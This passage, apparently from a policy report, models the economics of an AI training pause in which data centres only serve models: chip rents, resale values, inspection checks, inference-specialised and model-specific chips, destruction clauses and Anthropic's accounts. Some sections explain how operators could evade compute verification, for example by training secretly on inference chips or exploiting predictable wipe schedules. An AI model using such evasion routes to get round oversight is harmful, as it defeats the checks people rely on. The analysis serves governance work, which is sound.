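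The B300 now costs 14% more than the B200, so a comparable rent for a GB300 in early March would have been about $2.63 an hour. The resale case below assumes that a pause halves this to $1.30, which would make a GB300 with four years left worth about $30,000 (own calculation). The assumed rent is meant to be pessimistic, since even in those weaker markets renters paid more per hour than it costs a hyperscaler to own the chip, and growing demand for inference could fill the gap within a year.

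The resale case gives the same hourly cost as renting. Someone who buys a chip for $30,000 has to recover 98 cents an hour in capital and pay 32 cents an hour in cash costs, which adds up to the $1.30 rent.

| Case | Cost per chip-hour | Per million tokens, input and output | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens | One request (8,192 in, 1,024 out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | $2.31 | 13.5 cents | 7.1 cents | 65 cents | 0.12 cents |
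| Resale value after a pause | $1.30 | 7.6 cents | 4.0 cents | 36 cents | 0.07 cents |
| Cash cost | $0.32 | 1.9 cents | 1.0 cent | 9 cents | 0.02 cents |
| For comparison: retail rent today | $5.00 | 29 cents | 15 cents | $1.40 | 0.27 cents |

(Own calculation, at 70% utilisation and before any checks. It charges for full power in idle hours too, which slightly overstates the cost.)

A provider that rents its chips at today's retail rate therefore has about 16 times the cost of one that owns them outright and counts only cash costs. During a pause, one company could make money at a price that would lose money for another company serving the same model on the same type of rack.

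### Money already spent

Once a company has bought a chip, the purchase price should not affect whether it keeps the chip running. Suppose customers will pay only 5 cents per million tokens. At 70% utilisation, a GB300 earns 86 cents an hour, which is less than its full cost of $2.31. But only 32 cents of that is the cost of running it. The other $1.99 is capital cost, which the owner bears even if the chip is switched off. Running the chip therefore leaves the owner 54 cents an hour better off than leaving it idle (own calculation).

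The same applies after a bankruptcy. A new owner who bought the chips cheaply would have a strong incentive to run them, so customers should not lose much capacity for long, unless a dispute between creditors kept the site closed. Write-downs therefore probably pose little threat to supply, but the financial losses could still be large. A year after purchase, an owner paying for a GB300 over five years still has about $57,000 to recover. If the chip is then worth $30,000, the loss is $27,000 per chip, or about $1.3 billion for a 100-megawatt site (own calculation).

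Who takes that loss depends on the contract. SemiAnalysis describes a typical arrangement in which an AI company rents a large cluster for four or five years, and the chips' owner borrows against the contract for the same period. The AI company bears the loss while it keeps paying, because its rent was set before the chips became cheap. If it stops paying, the loss passes to the owner and then to the owner's lenders. In many of these deals, a hyperscaler has guaranteed the rent and would have to cover the shortfall. An owner on one-year contracts has less protection, because most of its rents would reset within months of the pause.

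Older chips are less competitive than their current rents suggest. SemiAnalysis found that, running DeepSeek R1 at one byte per weight, the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup. An H100 costs 28 cents an hour to run, with 13 cents for power and the same 15 cents for upkeep. A GB300 can produce an H100's hourly output for 14 cents, including the cost of buying the GB300 (own calculation). For very large models, a provider with enough GB300s would save money by leaving its H100s switched off, even though it had already paid for them.

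H100s have held their value partly because they are cost-effective for some training work, as SemiAnalysis noted in early 2026. A pause would end that work. H100s would still be useful for serving small and mid-sized models, and large ones as long as newer racks were scarce enough to keep token prices high. But their resale value would probably fall much more steeply than that of GB300s.

### What an idle month costs

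The Carnegie Endowment's model also helps in deciding whether to shut sites down or let them serve under interim checks. It follows a hypothetical 100-megawatt US site, full of GB200s, for 12 years. In its first months at full capacity, the site brings in nearly $200 million a month, at $10 per chip-hour and 70% utilisation. Its value over the whole period is about $10 billion.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used the model to compare the things that could reduce that value:

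| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 3 months late | $178 million |
| Opening 6 months late | $353 million |
| Opening 1 year late | $543 million |
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |

A one-year delay costs more than a doubling of electricity prices, which is why they tell governments to concentrate on speed. Each month of delay costs $45 million to $59 million (own calculation).

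Those figures are for a site that opens late, whereas a conversion would close one that is already running. When a new site is late, its owner can usually put off buying the chips, so most of the costs are delayed along with the revenue. The owner then loses money mainly because the same profits arrive later. Discounting $10 billion by one year at 6% gives a loss of $566 million (own calculation), almost the same as the model's result. During a conversion, the owner has already paid for the chips, and they age without earning anything.

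An idle month at an existing site therefore costs its owner the rent the chips could have earned, minus the power saved. For 47,000 GB300s, that is about $39 million if rents have fallen to $1.30 per chip-hour and $166 million if they are still $5.00 (own calculation, assuming the owner could have rented out every chip). Owners might recover some of this loss by keeping the chips in service longer, if a pause held back newer chips and if idle chips wear out more slowly. The cost would then be closer to the Carnegie figures for a delay.

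Serving under inspection would cost much less than any of these estimates. Fifty inspectors would cost about $15 million a year, on the assumptions used earlier for a site several times larger. Closing a site for two years to wait for secure devices would lose about $900 million at the low rent and $4 billion at the high one. Even if interim checks cut output to 54%, the worst case for a converted site, a site earning the low rent would make $18 million a month after paying for power (own calculation).

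Switching a site off makes commercial sense only if its chips would rent for less than about 17 cents an hour, the cost of their power. This calculation leaves out the value of safety. A government that thought interim checks left a real chance of secret training could reasonably decide that switching off a site was worth $39 million a month, and owners would probably ask it for about that much or more in compensation.

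Converting ten halls one at a time, as in the earlier example, loses the equivalent of two weeks of the whole site's output, worth roughly $20 million to $80 million at the two rents. Faster installation would shrink this loss proportionally, so operators would have good reason to pay for extra crews.

### How far the result could move

The table shows how the cost per million tokens, input and output combined, changes as we vary one assumption at a time. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, reports electricity prices from 4 cents a kilowatt-hour for hydroelectric power to 25 cents in Western Europe. The rows for checks use the earlier estimate of the shares of output that remained after conversion.

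| Assumption | Full cost | Resale value | Cash cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 70% utilisation, power at 8 cents, no checks | 13.5 cents | 7.6 cents | 1.9 cents |
| Utilisation of 40% | 23.5 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Utilisation of 90% | 10.5 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Power at 4 cents | 13.0 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Power at 25 cents | 15.6 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Checks, middle case (81% of output left) | 16.6 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Checks, high case (54% of output left) | 24.9 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
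| 40% utilisation, power at 25 cents and high checks together | 50.4 | 31.3 | 12.8 |

(Own calculation. It leaves out the cost of the checking equipment, which the earlier middle case put at 2%.)

Going from the cheapest electricity to the most expensive raises the full cost of a token by only 20%, but it nearly triples the cash cost. If token prices fell a long way, sites with expensive power would therefore be the first to close. Countries with costly electricity could lose local capacity in a slump even if their chips were as good as those elsewhere.

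Utilisation has a much larger effect on full cost, and a pause would probably lower utilisation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a site to be almost fully busy while it trains models and less busy once it switches to inference. Training jobs can run while customers are asleep. Without them, providers would need other work that can wait until night, such as processing large batches of documents, to keep their chips busy.

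Running the checks during those quiet hours would also make them cheaper. The table counts every hour spent on replay or memory wiping as an hour of lost sales, but a site with 30% of its capacity unsold could do much of both at night. If all of this work fitted into idle time, the checks would raise the cost per token by 18% in the middle case, rather than 23% (own calculation). Inspectors would then have to accept a predictable schedule for wipes, which might give a cheating operator time to prepare.

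The range for checks could be too narrow for some older sites. SemiAnalysis compared three software setups for DeepSeek R1 on B300s, which usually come eight to a server. With none of the main optimisations, each chip produced about 1,000 tokens a second. Spreading the model over many chips and separating prefill from decode raised that to about 8,000, and predicting several tokens at once raised it to about 14,000. The first two methods need fast links between servers. A GB300 rack has those links inside it, so it could keep most of the gain after engineers cut the network between racks. If a regulator also cut the links between B300 servers, their cost per token could rise several times, far more than the 25% the high case allows for losing the fast network. That strengthens the case for letting small groups of older servers keep their fast links, since eight or nine B300 servers hold about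 as many chips as one GB300 rack.

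## Choosing chips for new serving capacity

If demand doubles every year and factories supply no new chips, in the middle case demand would use up the capacity freed by a pause in seven to fifteen months, depending on how fast serving software improves. A planner then has four options: more general-purpose chips subject to checks, chips specialised for inference, chips with a single model built into the circuit, or no new chips.

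Cost per token is only one factor in choosing a chip. Chips bought during the pause will still exist if the pause collapses, and some would be far more useful than others in a renewed AI race.

### General-purpose chips

A general-purpose AI chip such as Nvidia's GB300 combines thousands of programmable arithmetic units with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Training and serving run on the same units. Nothing in the circuit makes training difficult, so a regulator has to rely on checks outside the chip.

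Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, suits serving better. Each chip has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as a GB300 but should read it at 22 terabytes a second, 2.75 times as fast, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). They expected the first shipments to reach only about 20. The chip draws 1,800 or 2,300 watts depending on its setting, compared with up to 1,400 for the previous generation, so its bandwidth per watt is 1.7 to 2.1 times as high (own calculation). Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops (50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) for inference, but the chip reaches that speed only when the data contain enough zeros to skip. Its speed on ordinary dense work is 35 petaflops, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the higher figure.

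New chips could also have built-in checks on their use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that issue signed certificates of their activity. A basic certificate would count operations, which is enough to enforce a training threshold. More ambitious certificates would show whether a chip was used for training or deployment, or confirm properties of a model and its training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates a lead time of two to five years for chips with stronger security, including the time needed to replace most existing chips.

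General-purpose chips are the least risky purchase for an owner because they can serve any approved model and will regain their value for training if the pause ends. A treaty partner would worry about them because they can still be used for training.

### Chips specialised for inference

Groq, an American chip company, put memory on the processor itself to avoid the trips to separate memory that slow down decode. This memory, SRAM, is very fast but takes up a lot of space. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025 in a $20 billion deal. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks had entered full production by August 2026, according to *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, and a rack holds 256 chips. Spheron's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPU Explained* (2026) gives each chip's memory bandwidth as 150 terabytes a second, nearly seven times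 that of a Rubin chip.

The main weakness of these chips is their small memory. A Groq rack holds 128 gigabytes, while a GB300 rack holds 20.7 terabytes. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 would fill more than five Groq racks (own calculation). Nvidia therefore sells them as a supplement to its Rubin chips. CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) describes Rubin chips processing the prompt and Groq chips taking on decode, with both working on each step of an agent's task. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested giving Groq chips about a quarter of the space in data centres meant for coding.

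Claims about their efficiency go well beyond the independent evidence. Spheron repeats a claim that they deliver 35 times more throughput per megawatt than ordinary AI chips. Nvidia presented a benchmark of the system at the Hot Chips conference in August, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) called it the first by a third party. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measured 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with a context of 100,000 tokens, which was four times as fast as competing platforms. But Gemma 4 31B is about a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the figure appears to be the speed for a single user. The cost of a token depends on how many users can share the rack at that speed, so a planner would need that number before ordering any.

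Several other companies sell or design chips in this class:

- **Cerebras** makes one enormous chip out of a whole silicon wafer, with memory spread among the processor cores. It powers OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode, which promises 750 tokens a second. That is OpenAI's promise and not a measurement.
- **Etched** fixes the order of a transformer's operations in the circuit, which leaves more room for arithmetic. The owner can still load the weights of any transformer. Etched claimed in 2024 that a server with eight of its Sohu chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens a second with a Llama model of 70 billion weights.
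- **Amazon** has had separate lines for the two jobs, Inferentia for serving and Trainium for training, though customers also serve models on Trainium.
- **Google** has at times made an inference version of its TPU alongside a training version. In April 2026 it divided its eighth generation in this way, into the TPU 8i and the TPU 8t.

Few of these chips are designed only for serving. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, separates accelerators that only do inference from those designed for both training and inference. It reports that the latest Cerebras system performs well when training across several machines, although customers now know Cerebras mainly for fast inference.

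Nvidia also planned a chip specialised for prefill, the Rubin CPX, with cheaper memory instead of HBM, since prefill doesn't need much bandwidth. According to Chu and colleagues, the price of ordinary memory then rose sharply, which removed much of the advantage, and Nvidia began looking at versions with HBM. Pause planners have another reason to be wary of prefill chips, because prefill resembles training and these are probably the specialised chips most useful for a secret training run.

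### Whether a chip can be made bad at training

Training is awkward on a Groq rack because the rack has little memory. Common training software stores about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and various running totals. R1 would need 10.7 terabytes, or 84 racks, plus space for the intermediate results that training also stores. A model with 8 billion weights would need 128 gigabytes, which a single rack could just hold (own calculation). The owner of a larger model could keep most of that data on the ordinary chips nearby.

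*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) concludes that owners could probably repurpose some inference chips for training without much effort. It cites a 2023 blog post whose writer did this with Amazon's Inferentia. Other inference chips lack the operations for backpropagation, which calculates how to correct each weight. That would stop most companies from training on them, but a determined government could run the missing operations on different chips or approximate them.

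To reassure a rival government, a chip would therefore have to be deliberately designed to perform poorly at training. The 2024 work estimated that developing one would take one to four years. Elsewhere it gives a lead time of at least two years for design and testing, plus time for mass production, and warns that this may be "effectively impossible" because future training methods could be designed around whatever the chip still does well. It rates the prospects for domestic regulation as better, because companies have fewer resources than governments and employees can report violations.

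Since then the industry has made serving chips faster, but that is a different goal. If anything, recent evidence suggests that these chips are quite adaptable. In December, NVIDIA (2026) described how to use its Groq chips to correct errors in quantum computers, a job unrelated to language models. The estimate of one to four years from the day a company starts work on such a chip still looks reasonable.

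One possible chip design would make the weights slow to change. Serving loads them once, while training rewrites them at every step. If each rewrite took an hour, a training run of 100,000 steps would spend more than 11 years on rewriting alone (own calculation). A cheating owner would try to keep the changing weights in the memory meant for key-value caches. Blocking that is hard because the model multiplies by cached data much as it multiplies by weights. Some training methods also use only forward passes, as serving does. They are inefficient, but a government with many idle serving chips might accept that.

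### Chips with one model built in

A model-specific chip stores the weights as a fixed pattern of transistors and wires next to the units that multiply by them. It never fetches weights from memory, so it needs no HBM and uses little energy moving data. It still needs some rewritable memory for the key-value cache.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced a chip in February 2026 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in. The company claimed about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. It had compressed many of the weights to 3 bits, which it admitted reduced quality somewhat. Llama 3.1 8B was old and small by then. At the same density, R1 would need 84 chips (own calculation), each with different wiring, and a design fault in any one of them would delay the rest.

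Nobody can retrain weights that are built into a chip. An owner could still train a small add-on to run beside them, or use the chip's answers to train another model elsewhere. Because of the second use, these chips should still be on a register, and their output should count towards any limit on producing training data. Apart from that, they would need much less checking than other chips. Inspectors could approve the design at the factory and sample finished chips, and a site would not need a replay to prove which model it was running.

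Fixed weights are also the main drawback. If users discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, the provider could filter requests and answers but couldn't correct the model itself. If a regulator withdrew its approval of the model, the whole fleet would be unusable. It would make sense to offer a model to the public on ordinary chips for a year before building it into a circuit.

### The H20, a chip that a rule created

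American export controls are a real example of a hardware rule that favoured serving. They first limited a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the limits. When the government extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, severely cutting its processing power without reducing its memory.

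| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 148 | 989 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Price | $12,000 to $15,000 | about $40,000 |

(Reuters reported the H20's price in early 2024. The H100 price is the one used earlier for estimating the value of a site.)

The H20 was a good chip for decode. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, its peak output is 20% higher than the H100's, and the delay between tokens is 25% shorter when few users share the chip. At the midpoint of the price range, a dollar spent on an H20 bought about 3.5 times as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on an H100. But the H20 was much slower at prefill. An 8,000-token prompt for R1 would occupy it for about 8 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for an H100, if each ran at half its rated speed (own calculations).

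Somala cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. At the reported prices, the total output would have been worth $12 billion to $15 billion (own calculation). Orders from ByteDance and Tencent jumped after DeepSeek released its models.

Somala wanted the United States to ban the H20. He argued that the controls were based on the assumption that progress came from training, just when reasoning models and AI research agents were making inference a source of progress too. He also opposed delay, because chips stay useful for serving long after they are obsolete for training. Nvidia replied that a ban would give the market to Chinese competitors. Huawei was planning to make 400,000 of its own AI chips in 2025. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July.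 In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

The H20 shows that limiting chips' arithmetic speed would do little by itself to enforce a pause. A million H20s, linked together and running at half speed, would take less than four hours to reach the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's agreement forbids. Training on them was not hopelessly expensive either, because the chip's low price meant that each unit of arithmetic speed cost only about 2.3 times as much as on an H100 (own calculations). According to Somala, the obstacle to training was that many of China's supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were really scattered groups with no fast connection. Those groups could still serve customers, which favours a rule on the links between chips over one on their speed.

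### When a special chip repays its design

Designing a chip costs a great deal before the first one works. If N is the cost of the design and the chip saves a certain amount on each token, then:

break-even volume = N ÷ saving per token

Suppose a company spends $500 million on an inference-specialised chip that serves tokens for 30% less than a new GB300. The GB300's full cost in the worked example was 13.5 cents per million tokens, so the new chip saves about 4 cents per million. The company breaks even after serving 12,300 trillion tokens. Fireworks AI, at 13 trillion tokens a day, would take more than two and a half years to serve that many.

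A model-specific chip could save more on each token, but only for one model. The table assumes that putting a large model into a set of chips costs $100 million and that the chips save 80%, or 10.8 cents. Taalas said it had spent about $30 million on its first product, which held a far smaller model. The last three columns show how many tokens a day the chips must serve to break even over a given selling life.

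| Chip | Break-even volume | Half a year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-specialised | 12,300 trillion | 68 trillion a day | 17 trillion | 6.8 trillion |
| Model-specific | 930 trillion | 5.1 trillion a day | 1.3 trillion | 0.5 trillion |

(Own calculation. The design costs and savings are assumptions.)

Without a pause, a model may lead its market for only a few months, and making a chip specific to that model takes up some of them. The chip then needs a volume equal to two-fifths of everything Fireworks AI serves. If a pause keeps the model competitive for five years, the chip needs only a tenth of that volume. A pause would probably help model-specific chips more than any engineering improvement would. Inference-specialised chips would gain less, because they can run new models anyway.

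Two things weaken the case. First, the company pays for the design before it earns the savings, so at 12% interest a chip sold for five years needs about 40% more volume than the table shows. Second, the company can't know how long the freeze will last. If it sees a 50% chance each year that training resumes or the regulator withdraws the model, it should expect about two years of sales and use the table's two-year column.

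The price of existing chips matters even more. In the resale case, a million tokens cost 7.6 cents on a second-hand GB300, compared with 9.5 cents on the inference-specialised chip in this example. As long as second-hand GB300s were plentiful, that chip would not recover its design cost at any volume. The model-specific chip, at 2.7 cents, would still be cheaper than second-hand GB300s, but owners who count only their cash cost of 1.9 cents could undercut it. Investors therefore have little reason to fund special chips in the first months of a pause, when the surplus is largest. Since the chips take years to develop, they might not be ready when the shortage came. A government that wanted them could guarantee to buy a certain volume, on the condition that the chips are poorly suited to training.

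### Limiting how many chips factories make

A government that wanted no new chips could control production fairly easily. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Astral Codex Ten describes a Plan A in which the United States and China would jointly tell the few chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors.

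Inspectors inside a chip factory could enforce a quota or allow only approved designs, so the controls don't have to be a complete ban. A ban would leave no new chips to divert, but customers would lose the service those chips could have provided. If demand doubled each year during a pause without new chips, it would be about three times supply by the second year.

Controls written for ordinary chips could miss specialised ones. For instance, inspectors might recognise AI chips by their large amounts of HBM, but Groq's chips have none. Monitoring TSMC would also miss Groq's chips, because Samsung makes them. These same features make the chips useful for adding serving capacity, since they don't compete with Nvidia's other chips for scarce memory or for space at TSMC, but the rules would still have to name them.

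### What the destruction clause costs

Plan A would allow a great deal of new computing and rely on a threat to keep it safe. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". 80,000 Hours mentions kill switches under the rival's control. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other side could reach them, and chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival.

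An owner has to earn enough each year to cover interest, wear and the chance of losing everything:

yearly capital charge = price × (interest + 1 ÷ life + p)

Here p is the annual chance that a broken deal leads to the destruction of the site. For a chip that costs $69,400, including its share of the rack, with 6% interest and a five-year life, the charge without the clause is 69,400 × (0.06 + 0.20), or $18,044 a year. That is $2.06 an hour, a little more than the $1.88 calculated earlier, because this simpler formula applies interest to the full price throughout. If p is 10%, the charge rises to $24,984 a year.

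| p | Capital charge per chip-hour | Full cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.06 | 13.9 cents |
| 3% | $2.30 | 15.2 cents |
| 10% | $2.85 | 18.5 cents |
| 20% | $3.64 | 23.1 cents |
| 50% | $6.02 | 36.9 cents |

(Own calculation, for a GB300 at 70% utilisation, with 32 cents an hour in cash costs and no checks.)

Past arms control agreements give a very rough idea of p. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement that lasts 30 years on average has about a 3% chance of ending in any year, and one that lasts two years has about a 50% chance. Plan A is hard to place in this range. A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario pointed out that the plan lacks procedures for joint decisions, and this lack makes a quarrel more likely.

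The data centres would not always be lost if the deal ended. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China responded as agreed, both countries would lose their data centres, and China would be no closer to winning the race. Citizens and companies would suffer immediately. If the deal has a 10% chance of failing each year and governments would then act one time in three, the yearly chance of losing the data centres, p, is about 3%, and the clause adds only a tenth to the cost of a token. But if lenders see only a one-in-three chance that the threat would be carried out, it will not deter a rival much either. Making the clause more credible will raise the interest that data centres pay.

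The clause raises the yearly charge on buildings by a larger percentage than the charge on computing equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a campus that draws a gigawatt at about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the equipment lasts 5 years and the rest lasts 20, the yearly charge is $8.6 billion without the clause and $12.7 billion when p is 10%. The charge on the equipment rises by 38%, and the charge on the buildings and power supply nearly doubles (own calculation). Owners would therefore want to put new chips into old buildings. A treaty should make clear whether a chip that replaces a worn-out one at an old site counts as new capacity. If it doesn't count, space at sites from before the deal would become very valuable.

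Private lenders may refuse to carry this risk. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of five large technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they already depend more on outside money. Governments could promise to compensate owners. When p is 10%, that would shift an expected loss of about $4 billion a year per gigawatt to taxpayers and so bring the cost of a token back down. It might also make the threat more credible, since owners who expected full payment would lobby less against carrying it out.

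### Whether new capacity makes a later race worse

The main objection to new capacity, raised by Forethought, is that it would speed up the race if the pause failed. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion would then be about 25 times as fast as one before the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could take a day.

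At that speed, a threat to destroy the new sites might come too late. Detection alone could take several days, and by then the cheating side might have copied its improved model elsewhere or sent troops to defend its data centres.

Supporters of new capacity have several replies. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, expects the danger to depend less on the explosion's speed than on how well people understand AI alignment when it starts, and a pause gives them time to learn. The explosion also need not run at full speed, since people and AI systems would both have some influence over it. Forethought grants that a faster explosion is little worse for anyone who already thinks it is almost certain to be fatal. The objection is strongest for people who think a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion.

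Most of the danger in Forethought's figures comes from the huge growth in Plan A, and an inference-only phase doesn't need that much. If chip sales stayed at their level for the year to mid-2026 and 10% of chips wore out each year, the world's fleet would be 2.4 times its starting size after three years. By the AI Futures Project's rule, an explosion would then be about 1.8 times as fast, rather than 25 times. The fleet would eventually level off at about six times its starting size, and the speed-up at about 3.6 times (own calculation, ignoring improvements in the chips). The speed-up would still be a real danger, but a much smaller one than under Plan A, and the added chips would provide enough capacity to meet doubling demand for about a year and a half.

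A chip that can't train models would help less in a race, but it would still help, because AI systems that do research run inference. Somala notes that more inference capacity lets more of them work at once. Only a model-specific chip avoids most of this problem, because it would keep running the old model while the racers moved to new ones. That protection is weak if the old model can already do useful AI research.

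Forethought proposes the opposite of Plan A. It would ban new computing and new factories, and let capability rise slowly through better software. It concedes that progress through more computing probably produces AI systems whose reasoning is easier to read. Its best argument is that governments can relax a limit on chips later, but if they start by building, they would have to destroy valuable property to change course.

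That argument also applies to an inference-only phase. The freed chips give planners most of a year before the shortage becomes serious. During that time, they could keep production at its current level, wait to build new chip factories until they know whether the checks work, and start funding the design of chips that are poor at training AI models, since that option has the longest lead time.

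## Testing whether providers can live on serving revenue

An inference-only phase needs companies that can afford to keep their chips running. Anthropic is the best test case because it published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated the accounts to the end of September.

### Anthropic with and without training

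Serving customers is very profitable by itself. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is a gross margin of 85%.

Research took most of the rest. Kahn gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research, but that figure probably covers all research spending, including staff, because Anthropic's entire computing bill for the period was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If serving took $2.4 billion of that bill, research took about $6.5 billion, or 73%. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) likewise puts serving at less than a third. The 73% share is higher than any research share in the earlier capacity estimate,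 so a pause could free more of Anthropic's chips than that estimate suggests.

The table recalculates the half-year results without research. The middle column assumes that Anthropic must still pay for 70% of its research computing and keeps half of its other research spending. The 70% comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of seven contracts worth $630 billion.

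| First half of 2026, in billions of dollars | As reported | Research stops, most contracts continue | All research costs end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Serving | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Research computing | 6.5 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Other research costs | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Sales, administration and the rest | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| **Operating profit or loss** | **−0.7** | **2.8** | **9.0** |

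(Own calculation. It treats the whole cost of serving as computing and leaves revenue unchanged.)

Anthropic would have gone from a small loss to a margin of 17% or 55%, depending on how quickly it could cut costs. Its third-quarter results suggest it could have cut some of them quickly. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but the company lost $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term deals made up half of the quarter's computing bill. If Anthropic had stopped training and let all these deals lapse, it would have made about $6.4 billion, excluding the donation charge (own calculation).

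### Payments that continue after training stops

The bigger problem is computing capacity that Anthropic has ordered but not yet received. Its commitments come to about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion before 2031, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

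If revenue stays at $80 billion a year, Sacra's estimate of the annual rate at the end of October, Anthropic would fall $12 billion short in the first year. This assumes costs other than computing of about $22.6 billion a year, based on the third quarter without the donations. Computing payments then average $116 billion a year through 2030, so the average shortfall would be $59 billion a year.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The table shows how long this money would last.

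| Yearly revenue during the pause | Result, year to September 2027 | Yearly result from then to 2030 | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | −$52 billion | −$99 billion | Mid-2029 |
| $80 billion | −$12 billion | −$59 billion | About the end of 2030 |
| $120 billion | +$28 billion | −$19 billion | After 2030 |

(Own calculation. It spreads the later payments evenly and ignores interest, taxes and any new borrowing.)

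These dates are optimistic in one respect, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments not included in the stated total. They are also pessimistic, because they assume that Anthropic cancels nothing and cuts no staff.

To break even in the later years, Anthropic would need about $139 billion a year, 1.7 times its October rate. It could earn that by selling more tokens even if each one became cheaper:

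largest price cut it can survive = 1 − 1.74 ÷ growth in tokens sold

Prices could fall by 13% if customers bought twice as many tokens, and by 57% if they bought four times as many (own calculation). The new computing capacity would make such growth possible, as long as the pause allowed suppliers to build it. A ban on new chips would probably free Anthropic from paying for capacity that never arrived, depending on the contracts, and leave the suppliers with the loss.

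The date of the pause also matters. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026 because it rented almost everything. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company now plans to equip its own data centres. If the pause comes after Anthropic has bought the chips, it won't be able to return them as it could if they were rented.

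OpenAI would have had more trouble, at least on its 2025 accounts. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, according to figures leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. If half of the Microsoft payments were for research, cutting research would have reduced the operating loss from $20.9 billion to about $12.4 billion (own calculation, which is rough because Microsoft also takes a share of OpenAI's revenue). OpenAI's revenue has since roughly tripled. If serving costs per dollar of revenue stayed the same and other costs did not grow, it would still lose about $3 billion a year without research. A better serving margin, which Anthropic achieved over the same period, would be enough to eliminate that loss.

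### Whether rivals would force prices down

All of these results depend on what happens to prices when nobody can release a better model.

One argument is that prices would fall towards cash cost, which covers only power, staff and upkeep. Customers already switch easily. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each release. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI when Anthropic launched a competing product. Open-weight models make switching even easier, because any host can offer the same model. Fireworks AI serves Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, from American data centres and keeps no customer data. Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, built its own model on an earlier Kimi model.

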